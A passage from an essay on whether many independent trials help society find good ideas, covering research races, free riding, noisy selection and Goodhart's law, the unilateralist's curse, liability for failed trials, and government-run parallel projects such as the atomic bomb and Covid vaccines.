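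The eight extra laboratories can be very expensive. If each costs £6 million to run, ten will enter, because a 0.065 chance of £100 million is worth £6.5 million. Together they spend £60 million for an expected benefit of £65 million. Two laboratories on different approaches would have the same chance of finding the drug and cost £12 million. The waste is smaller if extra laboratories find the drug sooner or, like extra scientists in Kitcher's model, make an approach more likely to work.

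Historians have long noticed that several people often make the same discovery independently. The sociologist Robert Merton called these cases "multiples". Dasgupta and Maskin note that multiples don't prove there is too much duplication, since a community that sensibly runs several trials will sometimes have several successes. Counts of multiples also understate duplicated work, because few historians record the teams that tried and failed. For the transistor, Dasgupta and Maskin cite an estimate that by the end of 1947 about 25 organisations could have built one as soon as they learned it was possible.

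### Racing and careful work

A race affects how well people carry out a trial as well as which one they choose. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They deposit their results in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which records objective measures of each structure's quality, so researchers can compare structures without relying on the reputation of the scientists or the journal.

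Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein was likely to be from what scientists knew before they began working on it. The more promising proteins attracted more competing teams, who finished faster but produced lower-quality structures. The link between a protein's promise and poor quality was much weaker among scientists in publicly funded consortia, whose jobs depended less on publishing first. This makes racing a better explanation for the lower quality than important proteins being harder to work on, although the consortia may differ from university laboratories in other ways.

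The finding is a problem for the search argument because competition did the most damage to the most important trials. Later researchers may have to repeat the work, and until they do, they may build on a structure that is less accurate than it could have been. Duplication has some value here that the models leave out, since a second team that reaches the same structure can confirm or improve it.

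In *Scooped!* (2025), Hill and Stein measured what teams lose by coming second in such races. Scooped teams were only slightly less likely to publish, and their papers received about a fifth fewer citations. So science does not follow the winner-takes-all rule that Strevens defended and Dasgupta and Maskin assumed. Because a team that comes second still gets most of the usual credit, teams probably feel less pressure to rush, and a crowded approach is safer.

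### Waiting for somebody else to try

All these races depend on the winner keeping a large part of the reward. If others can copy a success at once, each person would rather wait and use what somebody else discovers. This is the opposite problem, which economists call free riding.

Suppose each of ten bakers would gain £100 a year from a better recipe, whoever finds it, because all can copy it immediately. A trial costs £8 and has a 0.1 chance of success. The first trial is worth £10 to the baker who makes it, the second £9 and the third £8.10. The fourth is worth only £7.29, so the bakers stop at three, with a 0.27 chance of finding the recipe. Together the ten would gain £1,000 a year, which would justify 24 trials, with a 0.92 chance of finding it. Each baker would also prefer the other nine to make the three trials, so there may be even fewer.

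The formula is the same as Sah and Stiglitz's, except that the value of a success is one baker's share of the benefit. The more people can copy the result, the larger the gap between that share and the total benefit. So the rapid copying that the search argument relies on after a success also reduces the number of trials beforehand.

When a firm puts more money into one research project, it becomes more likely to beat the rivals working on that project, but it leaves them a better chance on other projects. Moraga‐González, Motchenkova and Nevrekar (2022), in *Mergers and innovation portfolios*, call the first effect business stealing and the second business giving. A merged firm would take both effects into account. Whether its choice of projects would then be better for society depends on which projects are most profitable and how much of their benefit the firm can keep.

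Free riding is less serious when the person who makes the trial gets most of the benefit. Someone who tries a new way of life for its own sake, as Mill hoped people would, does not need payment from those who later copy it. Neither does a baker whose recipe works only in her own oven. Free riding is most serious for expensive trials whose results anyone can use, such as a test of whether an old, unpatented medicine works for a new disease. A firm that paid for the test would have to share the market with every other manufacturer if the medicine worked, and if it failed, rivals would learn that without paying for their own test.

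The usual remedy is a patent, which lets the inventor charge for the result, or keep it to herself, for a limited number of years. In the bakery example, a baker who could collect the whole £1,000 would have reason to make many more trials. But she might collect it by forbidding the other nine bakers to use her recipe, and most of the town would then keep eating the old bread until the patent expired.

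## Who decides which trial succeeded?

In the calculations so far, we have mostly assumed that someone can tell which trial turned out best. In practice, people choose by an imperfect score, such as a tasting panel's marks, a month's sales or a referee's opinion. A town benefits from running many trials only to the extent that the score picks out the good ones.

### What an imperfect score does to the best of many

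Suppose again that the quality of loaves follows a bell curve with a mean of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10, but that the panel makes errors. Let c be the correlation between its scores and true quality, which is 1 if the scores track quality perfectly and 0 if they have nothing to do with it. When quality and errors are both normal, a loaf that scores one standard deviation above the average is only c standard deviations above the average in quality. The gain from picking the top scorer therefore shrinks by the same factor:

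winner's expected quality = mean + c × standard deviation × expected maximum,

with the expected maximum measured in standard deviations. Liu and Chamberlain (2019), in *What is the value of experimentation & measurement?*, derive this result for companies that choose among new product ideas. Brogden (1949), in *A new coefficient*, recalls his earlier proof that the correlation directly measures how efficiently a test selects, provided that scores and quality have similarly shaped distributions and a linear relationship.

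| Independent trials | Winner's quality if c = 0.3 | If c = 0.6 | If c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 3.24 |

The figures are standard deviations above the average. A good panel choosing from ten loaves picks better bread (0.92) than a poor panel choosing from a hundred (0.75). The poor panel would need nearly 600 loaves to do as well. If c is zero, extra loaves don't improve the result, and if c is negative, they make the chosen loaf worse.

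A town may therefore do better to pay for more judges than for more bakers. If one judge's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with quality, the average of six judges with unrelated errors has a correlation of 0.61. Suppose the town can arrange about a hundred tastings. If one judge tastes each of a hundred loaves, the top-scoring loaf will on average be 0.75 standard deviations better than the average loaf. If six judges taste each of sixteen loaves, it will be 1.08 better. But if half of the variance in the judges' errors comes from a shared prejudice, adding judges can't raise the correlation above 0.41. These figures also assume a bell curve. Where a few successes are enormous, many rough tests can still be best, as with the A/B tests companies run on their customers.

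An error that shifts every score by the same amount doesn't change which trial wins. A panel that gives every loaf ten points too many still picks the same winner, so Liu and Chamberlain's formula has no term for a constant bias.

### Why winners disappoint

When c is 0.6, the best-scoring loaf of ten averages 75.6 points on the panel's scale, but its true quality averages only 59.2. With a hundred loaves, the averages are 91.8 and 65.0. More trials therefore bring better bread but also a wider gap between score and true quality, because the loaf with the top score is usually lucky as well as good.

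*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. Its simplest case has three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate is right on average, with a standard deviation of one, yet the highest of the three averages 0.85. The overestimate is smaller when the true values differ. If they are one standard deviation apart, the chooser picks the best option 73 per cent of the time and overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 on average. If they are two standard deviations apart, the chooser picks the best option 92 per cent of the time and the average overestimate is 0.21. The original article gave these overestimates as 0.22 and 0.05, which *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traced to an error in the simulation.

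The remedy is to move each score towards the average, and to move the least reliable scores furthest. In the bakery example with c = 0.6, the panel should keep only 36 per cent of a loaf's lead over the average, which turns 75.6 into 59.2. This changes what the town expects of each loaf, but it can change which loaf wins only if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose that a single judge, as reliable as the panel, gives one loaf 80 points, while ten such judges, scoring independently, give another an average of 70. After adjustment the first loaf is worth about 61 and the second about 67.

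The design of the test also matters. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) compared eight versions of a language model setup on exam questions, with 64 questions available. When each version answered its own eight questions, the winner's score exceeded the best version's true score by 18.9 percentage points on average. When all eight versions answered all 64, the equivalent of having every judge taste every loaf of bread, the excess was 3.1 points, and the chosen version was also closer to the best one. Part of this improvement comes from giving each version eight times as many questions.

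Rare but enormous errors are more dangerous than frequent small ones. Suppose a loaf scores 100 points. If its quality is 70, the error was 30, and if its quality is 50, the error was 50. Under the bell curve in this example, an error of 30 is about 90 times as likely as an error of 50, so the score is strong evidence for the higher quality. If errors instead have a Pareto tail with exponent 2, the smaller error is only 4.6 times as likely, and a more extreme score is then weaker evidence of quality. At a score of 250, perhaps the result of a clerical slip, the errors would be 180 and 200, and the smaller is only 1.4 times as likely.

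*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes programs that generate many answers and return the one with the highest score. It assumes that quality has an upper limit and that scoring errors are unrelated to quality. If the errors are normally distributed, the winner approaches the best possible quality as the number of candidates grows. If they have exponential tails, the improvement levels off. With heavier tails, the winner's quality eventually falls back to the average, so beyond some number of trials, adding more makes the result worse. Selection can also do worse than a random pick if the bad options have the most erratic scores. Such declines were rare in the public collections of real answers that Gui and colleagues examined, and all occurred in coding tasks.

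These results are a mathematical form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, estimate that if errors follow a power law, a measure with a correlation of 0.9 may be safe only for picking roughly the better half of the options. By the same estimate, even a correlation of 0.99 would not justify selecting more strictly than the top 14 per cent. By contrast, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that when errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, stricter selection raises true quality without limit. A heavy tail in quality therefore helps a search, as in Jones's calculations, but a heavy tail in the errors can ruin it.

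### Should one approval be enough?

Often nobody compares all the trials at once. A bank must accept or refuse each baker's loan application as it arrives, and it can err by refusing a good project or funding a bad one. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) examines how the way decision-makers are organized affects these errors. In a "polyarchy", a baker can try another bank if the first refuses. In a "hierarchy", a branch passes the applications it likes to head office, which must also approve them.

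Suppose each screener approves a good project with chance 0.8 and a bad one with chance 0.3, independently of the others.

| Rule | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One screener decides | 80% | 30% |
| Either of two may approve | 96% | 51% |
| Both of two must approve | 64% | 9% |
| At least two of three must approve | 90% | 22% |

The two-screener rules give different results only when the screeners disagree, which happens for 32 per cent of good projects and 42 per cent of bad ones. One approval should therefore be enough if the projects they disagree about are worth funding on average. If a good project gains as much as a bad one loses, this is true when more than about 57 per cent of all projects are good. The threshold falls to about 12 per cent if a good project gains ten times what a bad one loses, and rises to about 93 per cent if a bad project loses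 ten times what a good one gains. Letting either screener approve a project suits cheap experiments with a large possible payoff, such as most new loaves, while requiring both suits projects whose failures are expensive.

These thresholds assume that screeners don't adjust their standards. Sah and Stiglitz show that competing firms are stricter than the offices of a hierarchy, because each firm knows that some of its applicants have already failed elsewhere. In one example with equal gains and losses, the polyarchy then earns more when fewer than half of the projects are good, which reverses the result for fixed standards. They suggest that this favours markets if bad ideas outnumber good ones. The example also assumes a particular distribution of errors, so it is better evidence that standards matter than that markets usually win.

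A second opinion also has to be independent. If two banks rely on the same credit score and always agree, both rules accept 80 per cent of good projects and 30 per cent of bad ones, just as a single bank would. The two-of-three rule accepts more good projects and fewer bad ones than a single screener, but it requires more reviews. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, weigh the extra reviews against the two kinds of error to find the best committee size and how many members should have to agree.

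### What profit measures

Once a loaf is on sale, customers judge it and the baker makes a profit or a loss. Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that this test can pick out good practice even if nobody in the market understands why that practice works. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Before long, the only people still travelling are on that road, and they may look far-sighted even though they chose it by luck. If the petrol stations were on another road, different travellers would keep going, even if everyone had chosen the same roads as before.

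Firms that lose money disappear, whatever their owners intended. If wages rise, firms that happen to use less labour have lower costs and are more likely to survive, so the typical firm comes to use less labour even if no owner decides to. Owners also copy what successful firms seem to have in common, and sometimes a mistake in copying turns out to be an improvement. For the search argument, this is a strong point in favour of markets, because selection doesn't require an official who knows what a good trial looks like.

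Alchian argued only that markets favor the better methods among those firms actually try, so they can miss the best method if nobody tries it. A firm can survive without maximizing profit, as long as it makes some profit and does better than its actual rivals. He compared this to a race that the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing.

A trial can also survive by luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Someone who met only those players might credit the leaders with skill. Similarly, a bakery's survival for a hundred years is little evidence of skill unless we know how many others opened at the same time. A longer test doesn't always help.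 Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) show that the average skill of survivors can rise at first and later fall when luck is lasting and heavy-tailed, because eventually only the extraordinarily lucky remain.

Even without luck, profit measures only what customers pay minus the costs the firm has to bear, which is narrower than benefit to society. Suppose one medicine would cure 1,000 poor people who can pay £5 each, and another would improve the hair of 100 rich people who will pay £200 each. The cure would bring in £5,000 and the hair treatment £20,000, so if both cost the same to make, the hair treatment is more profitable. Farrell and Shalizi make the general point that money has even more influence in markets than in politics.

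Profit also leaves out harm to people who are neither buyers nor sellers. If a clean oven earns its owner £10,000 a year and a smoky one earns £12,000 but does £5,000 of damage to the neighbours, competition favours the smoky oven, though the clean one is worth £3,000 more a year to the town. A tax equal to the damage would make the clean oven more profitable, but the government would need to know how large the damage is. Witt's example of the refrigerant gas shows how long it can take to discover such damage.

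High revenue may also come from high prices instead of efficient production. A bakery that makes 80 loaves an hour and sells them at £3 takes in more than one that makes 100 and sells them at £2. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson's *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* separates these effects and finds that efficiency and demand each influence which plants survive. Plants that produce more from the same inputs tend to charge less, and so do young firms. Studies that measure productivity by revenue therefore understate the productivity of newcomers. This supports the case for markets in one respect, because new entrants contribute more to productivity than economists had thought, but it also confirms that survival doesn't depend on efficiency alone.

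Profit is thus another score with its own correlation, c. This correlation is probably high for bread, which customers taste themselves and can stop buying tomorrow. It is lower where buyers can't judge quality, where the people in need have little money, or where much of the harm falls on others.

### Can an early lead keep a worse standard in place?

When products become more useful as more people adopt them, the order of the trials can affect which one wins. The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled this in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Suppose bakers choose between two ovens, and each sale of an oven attracts more repairers and spare parts for it. Oven A is worth £100 to its first buyer and £1 more for every earlier sale. Oven B starts at £50 but gains £2 for every earlier sale. The first baker buys A, and so does everyone after her.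 The 101st buyer gets £200 from A. She would have got £250 from B if the others had bought it, but since nobody did, B is worth only £50 to her. Each baker chooses sensibly, yet later buyers end up with an oven worth less to them than B would have been if the earlier bakers had chosen it.

Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) made the typewriter keyboard the best-known example. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, and typists learned it because offices had the machines. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments as showing that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

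Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They argued that the Navy's comparison was badly designed and that Dvorak had probably been involved in it. They preferred a 1956 study for the US government, in which typists retrained on Dvorak's layout took more than 25 days to regain their old speed and then improved less than QWERTY typists who received extra practice. Other studies found only a small advantage for Dvorak's layout. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that QWERTY had beaten many rival keyboards in its early years, and that employers could have paid for the retraining if switching had been so profitable.

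Dvorak's supporters question the impartiality of the 1956 study in turn. David later stressed that history can determine an outcome without making it inefficient. In *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan gave an inferior product a head start in small laboratory markets and found that participants still moved to the better one, though a few participants can change together more easily than millions of typists and offices. The keyboard is poor evidence that markets get stuck with much worse standards, because nobody has reliably shown that the rival was much better. Arthur's reasoning still holds where the gain from switching is real but no single firm could collect enough of it to pay for the move.

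### Votes, experts and prizes

A vote gives the 1,000 patients ten times the weight of the 100 people who want better hair. It also gives a say to neighbours who breathe an oven's smoke but never buy its bread. Farrell and Shalizi want power to be roughly equal for a related reason: powerful groups can block a solution that would benefit most people. But a vote counts a mild preference as much as a desperate need. If the 1,000 had slight headaches and the 100 a fatal disease, the majority might choose the wrong medicine. A voter also has little reason to study the results, because one vote rarely decides the outcome, whereas a customer who chooses badly gets a worse loaf.

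Experts can judge things that customers and voters can't, such as whether a drug works or a bridge will stand. But experts often have the same training, and so make the same errors. They also can't judge a result they haven't noticed. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, recalls an article that the blogger co-authored a year after Smith and Winkler's, with much the same content. The blogger's article has been cited three times in twenty years. He thinks Smith and Winkler's was better, but also wonders whether his article's dull title explains why it was cited so rarely.

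A prize fixes the test in advance and leaves the method open. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude to within half a degree, to be tested on a voyage to the West Indies. John Harrison, a clockmaker without formal scientific training, developed the winning approach, though many astronomers expected the answer to come from the moon and stars. A panel choosing proposals to fund might have passed him over. But a sponsor can use a prize only if it can define success beforehand, which is possible for longitude but hardly possible for Mill's ways of life. And when the test only roughly measures what the sponsor wants, a large prize encourages entrants to focus on passing the test instead of achieving the real aim.

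Harrison's watch lost about five seconds on an 81-day voyage to Jamaica, well within the limit. The officials in charge suspected luck and ordered a second voyage. Harrison resented this, but retesting a winner is a sound way to separate quality from luck, because a lucky result is unlikely to recur. The watch passed again on the way to Barbados in 1764.

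## When does one bad trial harm everyone?

So far in this example, the town has kept the best loaf and thrown the others away. But if one baker's experimental oven burns down the street, the neighbours lose their homes however good the other nine loaves are. Each extra trial adds a chance of a very bad result as well as a very good one, so having many trials is a disadvantage when society has to live with the worst result.

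### Living with the worst result

If results follow a bell curve, extra trials lower the worst result, on average, as much as they raise the best. If each trial has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster for the whole town, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10% with ten trials and 63% with a hundred.

Here, independence also does harm. If ten bakers all use one oven design, and the design alone determines whether there is a fire, the chance of a fire stays at 0.01.

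Many trials could lead to either a discovery or a disaster. Suppose each trial has a 0.1 chance of a discovery worth £1 million to the town and a 0.001 chance of a disaster that costs it £10 million, and that only the first of each counts. The first trial adds £100,000 of expected benefit and £10,000 of expected harm. With each further trial, the added benefit shrinks by a tenth, but the added harm shrinks by only a thousandth. The 24th trial would add £8,863 of benefit and £9,773 of harm, so the town should stop at 23 even if trials cost nothing to run.

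Mill defended experiments in living only "short of injury to others". Swan reads this limit as a direct application of Mill's harm principle, that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. *On Liberty* therefore gives the baker no right to endanger the street.

But Mill did not think every loss justifies interference. People who win a competitive examination or succeed in an overcrowded profession gain from others' disappointment. He thought the losers had no right to protection unless the winners used fraud, treachery or force, because society does better when people compete without worrying about such losses. On this view, a baker who loses customers to a better loaf has no complaint, unlike a neighbour whose house burns down.

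Risks are harder to classify than losses that have already happened. Mill allowed governments to take precautions, but warned that the power to prevent crime is easier to abuse than the power to punish it, since almost any freedom makes some crime easier. For poisons, he proposed warning labels and a register of buyers. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale because that would make poisons expensive, and sometimes impossible, to get for legitimate uses.

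### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten scientists each know how to make a dangerous virus, and publishing the method would do more harm than good. All ten want what is best for everyone, but each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging that publication would be good. If any of them can publish alone, and their errors are independent, the chance that somebody does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave this problem its name.

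In their model, each person's estimate of an act's value is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, one person has a 0.16 chance of thinking the act is good. The chance that at least one person thinks so is about 0.5 with four people and 0.58 with five. This can happen even if nobody is selfish and the estimates are right on average. The highest of several estimates tends to be too high, as with the score of the loaf that wins a tasting, and here the person with the highest estimate decides for everyone.

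Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 for sport. He expected them to do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have imported rabbits, but the story fits the model only if some of them considered it and decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues do not show that anyone did.

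They propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone do so less often, by just enough to cancel the bias. People can do this by sharing evidence and reasons before deciding, or by each requiring a higher estimate before acting. In one version of the model, if only one person can act, she should do so whenever her estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, each should wait for an estimate above 1.

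People can also keep their own opinions but let a law, a vote or a chosen person decide what they do. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the research.

The opposite error occurs when any one person can block a good act. Suppose each of the ten scientists also has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a good act harmful.

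| Rule | Harmful act goes ahead | Good act is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the ten may act | 0.40 | Almost never |
| All ten must agree | Almost never | 0.40 |
| One chosen person decides | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| At least six of the ten must agree | Less than 0.0001 | Less than 0.0001 |

Bostrom and colleagues mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes protect national interests, but others may reflect one member's mistaken view of the common good. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) notes that a unanimity rule also encourages people to hold out for a better deal, while any weaker rule binds some people who never agreed.

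Majority voting does best in the table because the errors are independent and everyone wants the same thing. If most of the scientists learned the same mistake from the same textbook, a vote would confirm it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who thought an act harmful may never have acquired the means to do it, so a vote among those who can do it may favour going ahead. Such a vote would also leave out most of the people the act affects.

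*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* argues that the curse is weaker among people who reason carefully. A scientist's decision matters only if nobody else publishes, and the others' silence suggests that they think publication is harmful. But if all of them keep silent for that reason, she can't infer their opinions from their silence, and she should trust her own judgement after all. The solution is for each scientist who thinks publication would do good to publish only some of the time.

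In one example, 15 scientists each judge correctly 75 per cent of the time whether a paper is good or harmful. Good and harmful papers are equally common, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A scientist who favours publication should then publish only about 15 per cent of the time. This gives a harmful paper a 43 per cent chance of being published, compared with 99 per cent if all the scientists follow their own judgement, but it also gives a good paper an 18 per cent chance of going unpublished. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time, so careful reasoning helps, but much less than talking to one another.

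*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that unilateral action has mostly benefited humanity and that people are already too inclined to conform. Bostrom and colleagues had raised a similar worry, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though a vote among the officials with access to them would probably have stopped him. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. They add that even if lone dissenters did more good than harm when everyone else was too deferential, this may no longer be true in modern science, which rewards originality. Neither side has counted how often unilateral action helped and how often it did harm.

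In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the model but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on for testing, because the later stages exist to stop dangerous drugs before they reach everyone. Most entrepreneurs overrate their ideas, but society gains when they try them. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for small chances of enormous harm, for new technologies and where regulation is weak. For example, when manufacturers put lead in petrol in the 1920s, governments were not equipped to catch the pollution.

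### An urn of inventions

The curse concerns people who mean well, but Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) also considers people who do not. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. People have not drawn a black ball so far, but they cannot put any ball back.

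Nuclear weapons require materials that are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city whatever the consequences, a world of eight billion people would contain 8,000 of them. Deterrence would not stop them, and halving their number would help little.

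Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He calls the present situation the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. He considers it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball.

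He argues that protection against every kind of black ball would require extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He imagines, for example, everyone wearing a device that continuously records sound and video for computers to check. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He considers the possibility of a black ball one reason to build such powers, but does not claim that their benefits outweigh their dangers.

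Bostrom concedes that a world government captured by a bad ideology "might never allow experiments with alternatives". By the search argument, this is a serious problem because nobody could compare the government's results with those of a rival. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* goes further and argues that such a government would itself be a catastrophic risk. States have committed many of the worst massacres in history, and a global state could use surveillance to suppress dissent and its power to make its mistakes last.

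The same essay argues that more inventors can make the world safer, because trials also produce defences. Suppose people make ten inventions in a random order, including a danger and its remedy. If inventions arrive one at a time, the danger comes before the remedy with probability 0.50. If they arrive in batches of two, the probability falls to 0.44, and in batches of five to 0.28, because the two are more likely to arrive together.

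This assumes that a remedy works as soon as somebody discovers it. A reader of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* replied that a dangerous technology may do its harm in one use, while protection may have to reach everybody and keep working. A virus can escape from one laboratory while factories are still making the vaccine. The author answered that a remedy should count only if it is cheap and powerful enough to counter the danger when both arrive together. But then the argument depends on how many dangers have such a remedy, which nobody knows.

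Bostrom also wants inventors to develop protective technologies first and delay dangerous ones. The mathematician John von Neumann doubted in 1955 that anyone could do this for long, because useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate (quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, 2023). Ćirković is more hopeful. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he proposes mapping possible technologies to find the dangerous ones in advance. He also suggests that totalitarian control may create more people who want to destroy civilisation, but his main illustration is a character in a novel, which doesn't show how often this happens.

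### Who pays when a trial fails?

Most failures are much smaller, but they still harm people other than those who chose the trial. When a bakery closes, its owner may lose her savings, her employees lose their wages, and a supplier may never get paid. Employees and customers usually had some choice, but they may not have known the risks. Mill accepted that governments could in principle act against adulterated goods and require employers to protect workers in dangerous jobs.

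Children have no such choice. A couple may choose to join a commune with unusual ideas about schooling, but their children may suffer most if it fails. Mill thought people should be free in their own concerns but not "in acting for another". He wanted parents to choose how to educate their children, and the state to examine every child each year from an early age. If a child could not read, the state might fine the father. This limits how much a failed trial can harm the child while leaving the method to the parents.

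Classical liberals have four main ways to keep the losses from a trial with the people who choose it. Liability makes people pay for the damage they do, insurance ensures that they can pay, consent lets others refuse the risk, and exit lets them leave if the trial goes badly. Insurers can also charge more for dangerous trials, which discourages them without requiring a ministry to approve each one.

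Liability fails when the damage is more than the person responsible can pay. Suppose a firm worth £1 million can earn £50,000 from a trial that has a 1 in 100 chance of doing £50 million of damage. The expected damage is £500,000, but the firm can lose only what it has, so it expects to pay £10,000 and goes ahead. If the law required it to insure against the full damage, a fair premium would be £500,000 and the firm would give up the trial.

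Insurers can fail too. They pay a few customers' losses out of everyone's premiums, which doesn't work if one event harms everybody at once. They may also lack the records to estimate the danger of something new. Before the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Japanese law made the plant's operator liable without limit but required only 120 billion yen of insurance or other security. Compensation has since passed 10 trillion yen, and the state had to finance the company and take control of it.

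Some damage is also irreversible. Thomas Austin could not have removed the rabbits from Australia however much he paid, and money cannot compensate the dead. Consent and exit do not help people who share an atmosphere with the experimenter or who are not yet born.

Sharing a disaster can even remove the reason for caution. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence in which the winner takes a large prize but everyone suffers if the technology causes a catastrophe. A racer who expects a rival to go ahead would lose the prize by holding back and still face the risk of catastrophe. The expected loss therefore doesn't affect the decision, and both may race even when the technology is worth less than nothing. In the model, a greater risk of catastrophe makes this happen under a wider range of conditions. The same reasoning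 applies to other races with a private prize and a shared loss, such as research that makes viruses more dangerous. In trials of this kind, a binding agreement or a ban may restrain racers when liability cannot.

### When people need one answer, or one large trial

Separate trials can also be a poor method when nobody gets hurt, because people sometimes benefit most from all doing the same thing. Mill thought the law might rightly guarantee a weekly day of rest, because a worker can hardly keep one while his competitors work. If everybody worked on Sundays, they would end up doing seven days' work for six days' pay.

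Britain's railways had this problem with track width. The Great Western Railway laid its rails about seven feet apart, while most other lines used 4 feet 8½ inches. Passengers and goods had to change trains at Gloucester, where the two widths met. Trains on the wider track did better in speed tests in 1845, but a royal commission recommended the narrower track, which already covered about seven times as many miles. Parliament required it for most new passenger lines in 1846, and the Great Western converted its last wide track in 1892. Engineers had learned something from trying both widths, but once the lines met, each additional mile of the wider track made travel harder. Choosing a standard early avoids this problem but may lock in the worse design.

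Other projects work only above a minimum size. Suppose a machine costs £1 billion and has a 0.5 chance of making a discovery, while anything cheaper has none. Ten teams with £100 million each would all fail, and more such teams would not help. Mill accepted that government might undertake great works where private enterprise could not.

Physicists had looked for a particle called the Higgs boson with an accelerator in a 27-kilometre tunnel near Geneva, but that machine lacked the energy to find it. European states and their partners paid for one much more powerful accelerator in the same tunnel, the Large Hadron Collider, and physicists announced the discovery in 2012. Ten accelerators at a tenth of the price each would probably all have missed the particle. Within this single project, two teams still built different detectors on the same ring and analysed their data separately, so that each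 could check the other's result.

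## Can a central authority run the trials itself?

Two detectors at the Large Hadron Collider were parallel trials inside a project that governments planned and paid for together. A planner who accepts the argument so far could do the same for other problems by ordering many different trials, comparing the results and spreading the best one. If that works, the search argument supports variety without supporting liberty.

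### Five routes to a bomb

The atomic bomb project is the best-known case of a government running the trials itself. A bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium and is hard to separate, or plutonium, which has to be made in a reactor. By Scherer's count, American officials first backed five ways of producing the material and carried four into production. In May 1942 they expected each of the five to cost about $100 million. Other histories count the methods differently. The Nuclear Museum lists four under review that May, and another, liquid thermal diffusion, that joined later.

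Opinions about which route was best changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the favourites were gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through fine barriers, and the centrifuge, which spins it. Less than a year later, officials cancelled the centrifuge plant because nobody could get the method to work well enough. Gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation produced the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, and reactors produced the plutonium for Nagasaki. An authority that funded only one favourite in 1941 might well have chosen the centrifuge, which later became the preferred method of poorer countries but was not ready in time.

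Germany's much smaller project suffered because rival groups of physicists competed for the same small stock of uranium and heavy water, and none of them ever had enough to make a reactor run. A stronger central authority might have produced better trials in this case.

The American officials also had an unusually easy selection problem. They knew exactly what they wanted, were the only customer, and could find out by testing whether they had it. Hayek's planner has to discover which goods people want as well as how to make them.

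### Six vaccines

In 2020 several governments each bought multiple Covid vaccines before anyone knew which would work. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, backed six, two from each of three technologies. The mRNA vaccines give the body's cells instructions for making a protein from the virus. The viral-vector vaccines use a harmless virus to deliver such instructions, and the protein vaccines contain the protein itself. The government also paid for factories and doses in advance, so that a successful vaccine could reach people at once.

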